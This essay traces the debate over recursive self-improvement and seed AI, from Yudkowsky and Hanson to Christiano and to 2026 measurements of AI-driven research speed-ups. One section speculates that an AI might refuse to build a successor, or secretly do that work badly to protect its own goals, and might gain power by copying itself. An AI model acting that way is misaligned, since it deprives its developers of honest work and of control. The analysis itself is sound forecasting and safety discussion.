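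Yudkowsky partly blamed his audience. He said that because everyone had been agreeing with Hanson, he had focused on persuading people who expected slower progress, and hadn't asked enough whether progress might be faster than he expected. If he had argued with someone who kept predicting shorter timescales, he said, he might at least have had the chance to be explicitly wrong about scaling.

Ngo thought the distinction between the two kinds of error was mainly semantic. He argued that anyone who uses self-improvement to predict how AI will go also assumes that nothing else will arrive first and make it less relevant, and that the argument is incorrect once it includes that assumption. Yudkowsky replied "Sure", and said he had since learned to state such assumptions explicitly.

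I think Ngo's point is the one that matters for a forecast, because someone can be right about what would happen under certain conditions and wrong to expect those conditions. Ngo also suspected that Yudkowsky's newer claims, about how powerful AIs would pursue goals, relied on the same kind of unstated assumption, and that another surprise could make them less relevant too. Yudkowsky accepted that another revolution might come before AGI, but he compared counting on one that brought exactly the right benefits to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matched.

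Yudkowsky also objected that Ngo had misread him. He said he had always presented self-improvement as how an already advanced AGI would get much further, never as how AI would reach human-level generality. He said he had written about it at such length because other people got stuck on it.

The old texts only partly support this, and "always" is too strong. In 2002 he expected human programmers to lead the work for a long time, but in December 2008 he thought an AI was more likely to improve itself to human level than to reach it through programmers' efforts.

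In follow-up comments later that September, Yudkowsky separated the two stages more carefully. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, had compared the danger to a pit with an edge. Yudkowsky added a "slide" leading up to it, on which an AI gets better because people give it more computing power or longer training. He had no firm view about how fast the slide would go, but he was confident that a long enough slide reaches the edge, after which the AI improves itself to superintelligence. He put the edge not very far above human level and possibly below it. He thought John von Neumann could very likely have gone over it if he'd had access to his own source code and been able to experiment on copies of himself.

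### The 2022 defence

Soares and his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger responded to Ngo's criticism on 12 June 2022 in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, which Bensinger expanded from Soares's outline. Soares had recently heard the same criticism from other people at OpenAI and at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, and he thought they had the history wrong.

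In this account, most people in 2008 either ignored AGI or doubted that it could get far beyond human ability. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected computing to keep improving at its usual rate even after AIs had joined the research. Hanson, as the post summarizes him, thought the power was in human culture, so superintelligences could not outstrip the rest of humanity. Recursive self-improvement was a deliberately modest answer to all of them. An AI that is good enough at AI research can build a better one, so there is at least one way to get far above human level. The argument still works if another way turns out to be quicker. Soares and Bensinger call it "super conservative" and consider it vindicated, since AlphaZero far surpassed centuries of human play without even being a general AI.

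This is a sound argument that human level is not a ceiling, but it leaves out most of what Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about in 2008. Yudkowsky had argued that AI's rise would be both fast and local, with one system far ahead of everything else. Hanson could accept that machines would eventually improve machines, as Christiano pointed out in a comment under the post, and still deny that it would happen so suddenly or in one place. Soares and Bensinger want readers to conclude that a sufficiently smart AI will "rapidly" leave humans behind, but showing that AI can surpass humans does not show that it will do so quickly.

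They conceded that a seed AI had been Yudkowsky's "top guess" before deep learning. They explained that in 2003 neither deep learning nor much else worked, so it was reasonable to think that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could make progress. Anyone who understood it could then build a small, clean AI and let it do the hard work of improving itself. By "clean" they meant that its makers would understand it, not necessarily that they would write every rule by hand. They also agreed that it was fair to criticize MIRI for being slow to see how far deep learning might go.

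### Did the institute plan to build one?

In a review posted under Soares and Bensinger's essay, a LessWrong user calls this version of the past misleading because the Singularity Institute intended to build a seed AI. The reviewer quotes the institute's website from about 2006, where the institute announced that it was looking for money to start a long-term project to create "recursively self-improving AI that displays true general cognition", which it called a Singularity seed.

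Other material from the period fits that quotation. *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), a blog post, reproduces an earlier self-description of the institute as a non-profit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", by which it meant creating smarter-than-human intelligence. The institute mentioned brain enhancement and links between brains and computers as possible routes alongside AI, so the 2004 text alone would not prove that it wanted to build a seed AI. LessWrong's reference page *Seed AI* is more specific and lists the institute among several organizations pursuing one.

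The reviewer's other quotation comes from a June 2011 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky jokingly called his employer the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions" and described how he and his colleagues tended to picture events. A programming team much like the AGI projects of the day has some deep insights, combines them with published ones, and goes into a basement to work. It comes back with an AI "smart enough to reprogram itself", and an intelligence explosion follows.

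The joke is weak evidence, but the basement story is hard to read as a minimal argument aimed at sceptics. Yudkowsky offered the story three years after the blog debate, as his picture of how things were likely to go. In 2013, the opening pages of Hanson and Yudkowsky's collected debate still described him as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement". He had also been writing about seed AI since 1999, nine years before the 2008 arguments that Soares and Bensinger describe.

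The reviewer is a little unfair to them, because "top guess" already admits that Yudkowsky thought a seed AI likely. But their essay omits the plan to build one, and asking donors to fund building a machine goes beyond using it as an example. Soares joined the field in 2013 or 2014 and wrote that he wasn't there during the FOOM debate, so he too was interpreting old texts for those years.

The argument came up again in late 2025, when the LessWrong post *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* criticized what it described as MIRI's plan, in about 2013, to build a world-altering Friendly AI. The post argues that the plan was bad even given what people knew then. A small team could never be confident that it had found every hidden safety problem, so it would have been either too cautious to switch the AI on or reckless enough to do it. The post also argues that success would have given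 a few people enormous power, which most of the world would not have trusted them with. One reply defends the plan as terrible but possibly better than the alternatives, since somebody was going to build superintelligence anyway.

Commenters disagreed about whether this had really been the plan. One, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered the strategy as making technical progress on alignment, building up a research field and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. Another found a passage from around 2013 according to which Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or an equivalent, creating Friendly AI. Another, unsure of the date, recalled a deliberate switch in about 2016. MIRI had wanted to design a Friendly AI that would act on humanity's behalf in general, but now wanted a much more limited AI that could do enough science and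 engineering to stabilize the world. Under the new plan, a team of people, probably running as software by then, could solve the full problem later and only then set off a foom.

These recollections are compatible if the plan changed over time, which I think is the most likely explanation. The documents from the 2000s clearly put the seed AI at the start of the plan. If the commenter is right about 2016, MIRI had by then moved self-improvement to the end, to be put off until the world was safe. Someone who arrived in between could easily remember the seed AI as one idea among several.

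### What the "big update" changed

Soares and Bensinger wrote that the main lesson of the previous decade was that people might "fumble their way to AGI", and that it might do extraordinary things before it did much to improve itself. If the first AGI's workings were tangled enough, they argued, it could work out nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone before it worked out how its own mind operated.

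That reverses the order in the old story, where an AI improved itself first and became able to build such things as a result. The reversal makes sense for a trained network, because skill at chemistry and understanding of its own weights are different abilities, and it may gain one without the other. LessWrong's *Seed AI* had already made a version of this point, noting that neural networks might have a much harder time improving themselves than a program built for that purpose from the start.

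Soares and Bensinger still thought it entirely plausible that people would instead set the first general reasoners to work on their own design and get a big boost. They concluded that deep learning had not undermined the argument for recursive self-improvement "in any real way". I accept that for the conditional claim that an AI good enough at AI research could improve itself a great deal. But it isn't true of the forecast, which relied on self-improvement to explain why the dangerous AI would appear so suddenly and why nobody would have time to react. If an AI can be dangerous without improving itself, either the suddenness needs another explanation or there may be more warning.

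In the comments under the post, Soares conceded more than he had in the post. He wrote that self-improvement is easier to start in a clean mind than in a huge opaque one, so it might not matter until the period of greatest danger was over. His median guess was that some self-modification would play a part, but he wouldn't be very surprised if it didn't. He also guessed that he or Yudkowsky, or both, had failed to distinguish the threshold for self-improvement from other critical thresholds, and he apologized for the confusion. He now based his expectation of a sudden jump mainly on human evolution, in which natural selection pushed our ancestors past some point and another process then took over.

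This admission fits the old texts better than the claim that the argument had been conservative all along. Yudkowsky and Soares changed their minds about what has to happen before AI becomes dangerous, and they gave deep learning as the reason. They reinterpreted the earlier argument when they suggested that self-improvement had mostly been a debating point, or had never been meant to get AI to human level.

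The part they kept is hard to test. Yudkowsky's confident prediction in 2021 was about an AGI significantly beyond humans in all respects. A model that outperforms mathematicians but runs an office worse than an office manager doesn't meet that condition, so he can say that its failure to start an intelligence explosion isn't evidence against him. That would be reasonable, but then he couldn't count the model's successes as evidence for an explosion either. Researchers can run a better test on AIs well below that level by measuring how much an AI's help speeds up the work of building the next one.

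## Does AI that does AI research match the old picture of self-improvement?

AI companies' models now write much of the code for the next models, and help run experiments and find faults in training. Some company leaders call this recursive self-improvement. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term just as broadly, for everything from AI that helps researchers a little to AI that does all the research. Used this way, the term covers both Yudkowsky's seed AI and an engineer using a good coding assistant.

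The online magazine Foom reported that researchers were planning a first formal workshop on recursive self-improvement, to be held at a leading AI conference in April 2026, and expected over 500 people. David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the research "completely wild and crazy". One organizer told the magazine that such work was still at an early stage and that he would welcome research on its safety.

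### A program that edits itself and a company that trains successors

| | Seed AI | AI company in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The AI's own source code | The training program, the training data and the software around the model |
| Who steers | The AI, after a stage led by programmers | Researchers, who give models a growing share of the work |
| Length of a cycle | Perhaps minutes | Months for a new main training run, less for smaller changes |
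| What limits it | How fast the AI finds improvements in its code | Computing power, experiments, training time and human decisions |
| Result | The same AI, improved | Usually a new model, which people have to test again |

The AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 example could replace its own memory routine because that routine would be a distinct piece of code. A language model that loses track of what it read in the middle of a long document has no such routine to rewrite. The fault comes from billions of unlabelled weights that also help with grammar, arithmetic and everything else the model does.

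A seed AI could also keep its reasoning code separate from its stored facts, and check a change to the code without going through all the facts. Training mixes the two in a model's weights. If a model altered some of its weights to get better at chemistry, it would have to test the new version on many examples to find out what else had changed, and it might miss a change in its goals.

A model that does AI research works mostly on things outside its own weights. It can propose a change to the training program, which is ordinary readable code, but the benefit appears only when somebody trains a network with the new program. It can also write practice problems for its own further training. That training changes its weights, but through the usual small automatic adjustments, which nobody understands. Finally, it can speed up the arithmetic that runs it or rewrite the software that gives it tasks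 and tools. These last two changes are quick and come closest to what a seed AI was supposed to do, but they leave the network's knowledge unchanged.

Experiments also slow the process down. A model can think of a thousand changes to a training program in an afternoon, but neither it nor its makers can reliably pick out the good ones by reading them, so the company has to train small networks with the changes and then check whether the best changes still help in a large network. Every trial uses chips that another trial could have used. A smarter researcher wastes fewer trials but still needs chips to test the ideas that look promising.

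Better algorithms can get more out of existing chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a company can match last year's model with about a sixth of the computing power. This supports Yudkowsky's old point that an AI could reinvest its gains without first building chip factories. But Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which makes sense if researchers need it to discover better algorithms.

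### Christiano's objection to the threshold

In June 2022, Christiano described a rival picture in a comment under Soares and Bensinger's essay. He treated making AI better as one job among many. If AIs were about as good at every job relative to people, they would overtake AI researchers at roughly the same time as everyone else. But he expected their abilities to be uneven, and guessed that AI would outdo people at perhaps 15% to 60% of tasks before it outdid them at AI research. He also expected models to take over some parts of research while people still did others, so progress would speed up over years.

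Christiano contrasted this with MIRI's view as he understood it. In that view, an early AI improves some parts of its design and makes quick gains, then stalls because it still depends on people for the rest. Then a single innovation pushes k, the size of the further gain that each gain makes possible, above 1. After that, the AI needs no human help and improves itself far faster than its makers ever did. Christiano thought k would pass 1 long before takeoff, while AI was still a slow researcher. Even with k above 1, each round of improvement can take years.

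He had given his main reason in an earlier conversation with Yudkowsky. He argued that when AI takes over research from people, it must be improving AI about as fast as people were, because if it had been much faster, it would have taken over sooner.

Suppose human researchers double an AI's ability every year, and the AI's own research simply adds to theirs. If the AI does a tenth as much research as they do, the doubling time falls from twelve months to about eleven. If it does as much as they do, the doubling time falls to six months, and if it does nine times as much, to a little over five weeks. For ability to double in a day, the AI would have to do hundreds of times as much research as they do. Christiano thinks people would first see the AI match human researchers, then do twice as much, and could forecast the takeoff from the speed of human-driven progress.

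This argument depends on the AI's research ability rising fairly gradually. Christiano still did not expect a leisurely transition. He thought there was a reasonable chance that the world economy would double within one year before it had ever doubled within four, but a very low chance that takeoff would last only weeks or come from a small team. He also saw evidence against the "codic cortex", the seed AI's special sense for code, because the models that write code had learned to program in much the same style as people, using the same tools.

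### Replies to Christiano

Soares cited human evolution in response. Another commenter in the thread gave reasons to expect thresholds in research itself: scientific ideas often make little sense until the last piece is found, and a new field can then lead quickly to others.

One commenter pointed out that a language model's average error falls smoothly as the model grows, while particular skills appear abruptly. The commenter argued that a model unable to combine ideas from two fields would produce no useful papers combining them, but its successor might produce five good ideas at once. An AI that understood neuroscience, chips and learning theory together might make training 100 times as efficient. Christiano answered that AI would develop such designs slightly faster than people do before it could develop them radically faster.

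One reader of his earlier conversation with Yudkowsky argued that a steam locomotive missing one essential valve moves only as fast as people can push it, perhaps one kilometre an hour, and that once somebody fits the valve, it accelerates to a hundred without ever cruising at twenty. Another reader objected that real steam engines began as weak, wasteful pumps and needed many improvements before they could move their own weight. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that the first atomic bombs were feeble compared with later ones but still had an enormous effect.

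None of these comparisons shows how many essential parts AI research has, or whether one missing part would stall all the others. But by 2026 models were doing a substantial share of the research while people still directed it. Christiano had predicted this middle stage, which has no equivalent in the comparison to a locomotive missing its valve.

### The predictions due in mid-2027

Christiano offered predictions for the five years ending in June 2027 and invited Soares and Yudkowsky to say where they disagreed. Soares preferred to predict the results of specific experiments, because he had no sharp expectations about what the field would achieve in the near term. Christiano accepted that they might agree with all his predictions, but said that if so, they shouldn't cite anything from those years as evidence for their view over his.

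He expected AI to automate AI research by doing recognizable programming and research work, somewhat clumsily, trying many things in small steps and relying heavily on human oversight. This describes late 2026 well. He also expected large labs to build the most powerful systems, with computing budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought a single innovation might cut the computing power needed for an impressive result by a factor of two, or perhaps ten, but not a hundred. Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly gain is compatible with this, since several modest innovations can combine to produce a sixfold gain.

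He was less confident, at about 50%, that most progress would come from a few familiar sources: larger networks, better training data and objectives, better architectures and optimization, and better ways of organizing models into teams. He also expected AI's usefulness to rise smoothly, without odd behaviour near a threshold.

His most precise prediction was that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems should be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other work. His median estimate was about $1 trillion. He attributed to MIRI the view that the world would still look relatively normal just before the threshold.

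The writer Benjamin Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 when he wrote. In October, he reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion in combined annualized revenue by July. Competition tends to keep prices below the value customers receive, so the lower end of Christiano's prediction looks plausible. It is less clear that the total is near $1 trillion, and some of the revenue comes from the same programming work that speeds up AI research.

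### How much faster is AI research?

The two companies with the most informative figures give different answers. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

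In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. He and the October report could both be right. If improvements get harder to find, as Hanson argued, a lab may need more help from AI each year just to keep a steady pace. Still, a remark in an interview is weaker evidence of a speed-up than a measured trend.

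The evidence for a speed-up is stronger at Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had staff at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

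Much of the public case comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress has doubled in speed overall, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast, which is close to the condition in Christiano's prediction about money.

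Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can check the benchmark trend much more easily than the claim about bottlenecks.

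The benchmark estimate varies a lot with the method and depends on the starting point. Alternative analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. In Anthropic's estimates from April 2026, growth rose 1.86-fold if the change began with its Opus 4.5 model and 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6.

Another possible cause is the new training method behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The research group Epoch AI found a speed-up on three of the four measures it examined and linked it to these models. They showed a one-off jump, then a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. The training method could therefore produce much of the acceleration even if people had invented it without AI's help. METR accepted that factors other than AI had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

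### Why code and surveys are poor measures

Anthropic's code output grew about eightfold, but that doesn't mean its research became eight times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR analyzed the difference in July 2026. A researcher might spend half the week writing code and half deciding what to try, and need the two in fixed proportions. If coding became instantaneous, the researcher could spend the whole week deciding what to try, which would only double the number of projects and the amount of code they need.

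An eightfold rise in code therefore implies that the proportions are flexible or that much of the extra code has little use. In one version of the model in METR's July 2026 note, coding and other work depend heavily on each other, so coding must have become at least 23 times as fast, and researchers 2.75 times as productive overall. In another version, more code can largely replace other work, so researchers spend nearly twice as much time coding and produce 4.2 times as much code per hour. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. A commenter thought that easier coding might let a team test many more product ideas and still find good ones about as often as before.

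Surveys have different problems. Power users at Anthropic reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of more than three, according to a post quoted by the LessWrong user wunan. The post's writer suspected that the numbers were inflated, and another user noted that earlier METR research had found that people overestimated how much AI helped them. In its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR also considered the company's staff survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

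Experiments with developers can instead underestimate how much AI helps. In METR's February 2026 update on one such study, the tasks where developers expected AI to help most were systematically missing, so the measured speed-up was probably too low. Because of these biases, it is also useful to look at how finished models perform on benchmarks, although benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers.

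If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic now makes a year's worth of earlier progress in about six months. To do it in a week, it would have to progress 52 times as fast as before. The current speed-up is far below the old forecast but above some recent expectations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

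In August, Anthropic publicly put the speed-up at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

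### Would an AI want to build its successor?

The old picture assumed that an AI would improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, a paper first published by Lawfare, disputes this. Nobody has a reliable way to give a more capable AI the goals its maker intends. An AI that builds a smarter successor therefore faces the same danger as its own makers, since the successor may be a powerful competitor with its own goals. The paper concludes that explosive cycles of self-improvement are less likely than older accounts assumed.

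This objection is stronger against AI built from opaque networks than against a seed AI. The seed AI Yudkowsky described would have understood its own code and could have tried to preserve its goals in each new version. A network that can't interpret its own weights has no comparable way to check its successor's goals.

The objection has limited force because people face the same danger and are building more capable AI anyway, partly because they fear that a competitor will do it first. An AI that expected its makers to replace it could make a similar calculation. It could also gain power by running more copies of itself or getting better tools, with less risk to its goals than training a new network. As long as companies decide when to train the next model, an AI's reluctance matters only if it can refuse the work or secretly do it badly. Even then, the company could notice the poor results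 or use a more cooperative model.

### Evidence that would separate the two pictures

If Christiano is right, the speed-up should rise through 3, 5 and 10 times as models take over more of the research, and other developers should see similar gains as methods spread. With a threshold of the kind Yudkowsky described, AI's contribution might instead level off while people still did some essential part of the research, then rise sharply when a model learned to do that part too. Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal figures has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and possibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz also thinks that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

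Ord argues that such extrapolations are unreliable in both directions, because whether rising growth rates lead to an explosion depends on what happens after the period observed. In one scenario he considers plausible, progress accelerates while machines replace people in research, then settles into a faster but steady exponential, and finally levels off. Midway through the acceleration, this could look much like the start of an explosion. He suggests that governments require labs to report how long each improvement cycle takes.

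Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that each company publish the share of its AI research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first and last would help show whether progress keeps speeding up when computing power does not. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing limits on progress partly on a model's prediction error after its first stage of training. Kaplan points out that this measure misses the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so it would not show a sudden gain there.

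According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's public models could be read as showing one jump, at a model called Mythos, and otherwise little change in the rate of progress. When he included unreleased internal models, the jump looked like part of a broader acceleration. Anyone who judges Christiano's predictions in June 2027 from public releases alone could therefore mistake a gradual rise inside a company for a sudden leap.

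## What became of the small team that would write AGI from an insight?

The companies whose research speed METR and others now try to measure have thousands of employees and enormous computer clusters. In 2011 Yudkowsky expected a much smaller team, which he described in a debate with Hanson that year as building a "brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, which a LessWrong user typed up from the recording, also includes his reasons for thinking a team that small could succeed.

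Yudkowsky thought that AI seemed hard mainly because people were confused about it. He contrasted it with building a star, which people know is hard because someone would have to gather a huge amount of hydrogen. Nobody knew how to build a mind, so the job felt enormous, but he thought that feeling was not evidence of how much work would remain once the confusion cleared. He wasn't very afraid of a government project, because he didn't believe that more people or more computers would solve the problem. He thought it needed very bright researchers with a good method and no duty to report progress every two years.

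He also guessed how much was left to understand. He pointed again to the small size of the genome, with only about 30,000 genes for the whole body, and called the brain simpler than Windows Vista. Counting the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality as one major insight, he estimated that the field still lacked about ten more of that size, definitely not one or a thousand, and probably not a hundred. He admitted that this was mostly intuition.

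A few talented people might find ten insights before anyone else, but could hardly find a thousand. Yudkowsky said the Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. That plan makes sense if progress toward AGI is limited mainly by a shortage of insights.

The genetic argument is weaker than it looks. The size of the genome limits how much information it takes to describe a newborn brain, but we can infer little from it about how hard that description is to discover, or how much computing a machine needs to learn what an adult knows. A commenter on the transcript similarly argued that one megabyte containing a thousand deep insights would be far harder to understand than a vast file that mostly described parts and contained only ten.

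### Hanson's city in the desert

Hanson argued in 2008 that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. In his 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, which they reprinted in full, he said they disagreed about architecture and content. Architecture is the overall structure that lets a mind learn, and content is everything the mind contains, such as facts, routines and strategies. Hanson thought Yudkowsky cared mostly about architecture, while he himself thought content mattered more.

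Hanson compared a mind to New York City. The city has obvious design faults, such as misplaced roads and subways, but he predicted that few people would move to a better-designed city built in the desert, because a city is valuable mainly for the people in it and the particular things they do. Similarly, an AI in a basement that knows hardly anything would start far behind the rest of civilization. Unless it could inherit what people already know, it would need an "almost inconceivable advantage over us at learning" to catch up.

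Yudkowsky answered with the example of chimpanzees, which have almost the same brain areas as people and some skills that people lack, such as fishing for ants with a stick. Yet chimpanzees don't outperform people in any branch of science by having more of the relevant content. He concluded that a small difference in architecture can outweigh millions of years of accumulated content. Hanson replied that if you improved the brains of a few humans and left them alone in a forest, everyone else would still outcompete them by drawing on a whole society.

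The small-team claim requires a machine that learns very quickly, and it requires one team to get that machine well before the others. Hanson repeatedly raised the second requirement. Many people have fast computers in their basements, so the winner's design would have to beat all of theirs. Yudkowsky expected one team to get far ahead because AI projects tended to write their own code and make little use of what other projects' programs had learned. He compared them to species, which share genes only among themselves. He expected the first prototype that really worked to have a large advantage, and he pictured it running on a two-gigahertz processor.

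### What the team would have written

Yudkowsky's design for AGI was not symbolic, though some critics remember him as a believer in symbolic AI. In that approach, which dominated the field's early decades, programmers give a machine statements made of labels, such as "a hamburger is a food", and rules for deriving further statements. In *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) called both symbolic AI and neural networks "flat wrong". But he also wrote that programmers would have to write thought "BY HAND with LOTS OF HARD WORK", so critics have some reason to call his design hand-coded, at least in 1998.

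He wanted programmers to write the small operations that make up thinking. For example, he admired Copycat, a program by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that finds analogies. Copycat builds analogies from simpler steps, such as detecting a bond between two items or putting several items into a group, rather than looking them up in a list.

In 2002, Yudkowsky explained what he thought was wrong with symbolic AI by imagining researchers who want a machine to add but don't know how addition works. They store sums one at a time, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 21 + 16 = 37. To cover every pair of numbers that an ordinary 32-bit processor can add, they would need about eighteen billion billion entries. The processor needs only a few rules for combining digits. Yudkowsky thought symbolic AI made a similar mistake with concepts, because it stored labels and left out what gives them meaning. If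 somebody replaced every label in such a system with a random code such as G0025, nobody could work out whether that code had stood for a hamburger or a chair.

Yudkowsky's own design had five levels, from code up to deliberation, and he used the example of imagining a triangular light bulb to show why the middle ones mattered. Most people can picture one at once, and he pictured a glass pyramid with rounded edges. To form this image, his mind had to take the shape from "triangular" and ignore any colour, turn a flat figure into a solid one, and smooth the edges because sharp glass is dangerous. He concluded that concepts must be able to act on mental images, so an AI would need something like senses before it could have real concepts, and concepts before it could have thoughts. The team would have to design each level to work with the others. The theory took up 113 pages when it was published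 as Yudkowsky (2007).

In the 2002 text he also mocked the early claim that neural networks used the same parallel architecture as the human brain. He thought the comparison should have been to an earthworm's brain at most.

In *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, a blog post from 17 November 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that outsiders still treated neural networks as a revolutionary idea after thirty years without producing general intelligence, although he added that this record alone proved nothing. He also predicted that old-fashioned symbolic systems would never produce it, even on a computer the size of the moon. MinibearRex (2012), summarizing the post for its LessWrong rerun, described the two approaches as just two of many possible designs.

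Today's image generators can draw a triangular light bulb because they were trained on enormous numbers of examples, and nobody had to design a level for concepts first. Yudkowsky was right that stored labels were not enough, but wrong that people would have to work out and build what was missing.

### The change of mind

In October 2013 Yudkowsky still had a particular project in mind, though he was less sure who would run it. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him saying that the work did not necessarily have to happen "in MIRI's basement". He had never had much hope of going to some unknown AGI project thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, with research that would make its AI safe.

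Soares and Bensinger say MIRI became more seriously interested in deep learning the same year, though its researchers still doubted that it would be the first route to AGI. Soares recalled that at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, he gave deep learning a 10–40% chance of "going all the way". He and Yudkowsky raised their estimates after AlphaGo, and he thought they had raised them more than many people around them had. In 2022 he considered it fairly likely, but not completely obvious, that the first AGI would come from something like deep learning.

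Soares accepted that he and Yudkowsky had lost credit to people who were enthusiastic about deep learning before late 2015. He singled out Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had made specific early predictions that came true. The numbers are hard to judge because Soares was recalling his own view seven years later and didn't give a figure for Yudkowsky. The exact figure matters, since someone who gave deep learning a 40% chance in 2015 has little to explain, but someone who gave it 10% was leaning heavily towards other approaches.

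Soares and Bensinger thought Yudkowsky had been surprised that people learned so little about how intelligence works, and that they still found fairly brute-force methods of producing a lot of it at an affordable cost. By 2021 Yudkowsky himself was struck by how simple a design could be. In a 2023 TED talk, he made a "wild guess" that AI smarter than humanity would take between zero and two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

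His estimate of the number of missing ideas had therefore fallen from about ten in 2011 to two at most. Small teams had still fallen behind, because the best ideas only worked well with a great deal of computing power. If ideas had been the main obstacle, a small team should have had a better chance than ever.

### Scoring the debate

Yudkowsky has a good case that events went further than he had argued to Hanson, at least about the simplicity of the method. One commenter on the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) estimated that a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model. The same training method works for law, chemistry and poetry, without a separate reasoning system for each. Hanson had cited Douglas Lenat, the creator of EURISKO, as an expert who agreed that content mattered most. Lenat spent decades having people enter common-sense knowledge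 into a computer by hand, and that project did not lead to today's AI.

Hanson was right about the importance of content in another way. He said that a machine would have to inherit what people know, and language models did this by training on an enormous amount of human writing. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky also imagined a newcomer that "sucked all that content" it wanted off the internet, but its architecture already made it a superb learner, whereas language models got much of their ability from the human writing itself.

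Yudkowsky's expectations about hardware were badly wrong. Byrnes's essay cites Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, mostly during 2022. A two-gigahertz processor doing one operation per clock cycle would need more than 300 million years to do that many.

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Another comment on Byrnes's essay, from 2025, puts the price of 3 × 10^23 operations at about $200,000. At that price, 10^26 would cost about $67 million. A well-funded start-up could raise that much, but the money would cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says more generally that AI is not an "armchair science".

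Hanson was also more accurate about whether one project would leave the others behind. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models, and the best openly released Chinese models were some months behind. Ideas spread much as he had expected. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT series on it. Companies have since become more secretive about their insights, much as the Singularity Institute planned to be, and a commenter on Byrnes's essay described recent improvements in training methods as largely proprietary. This secrecy has not given any company a lasting monopoly.

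Hanson's comparison with New York was less successful. He would have expected a new AI company to struggle against Google, much as a new city would struggle to attract people from New York. But OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, both caught up with Google, which had far more employees, money and data. They needed a general method that worked and investors willing to pay for computers, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view of technology than to Hanson's. However, they were no longer small teams by the time they caught up.

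The story of a small team building AGI in a basement required the method to be simple and finding it to be most of the work. The first requirement held up much better than the second. With language models, the expensive part of the work came after the central idea was public, so having the insight first did not guarantee winning.

### Byrnes and the next basement

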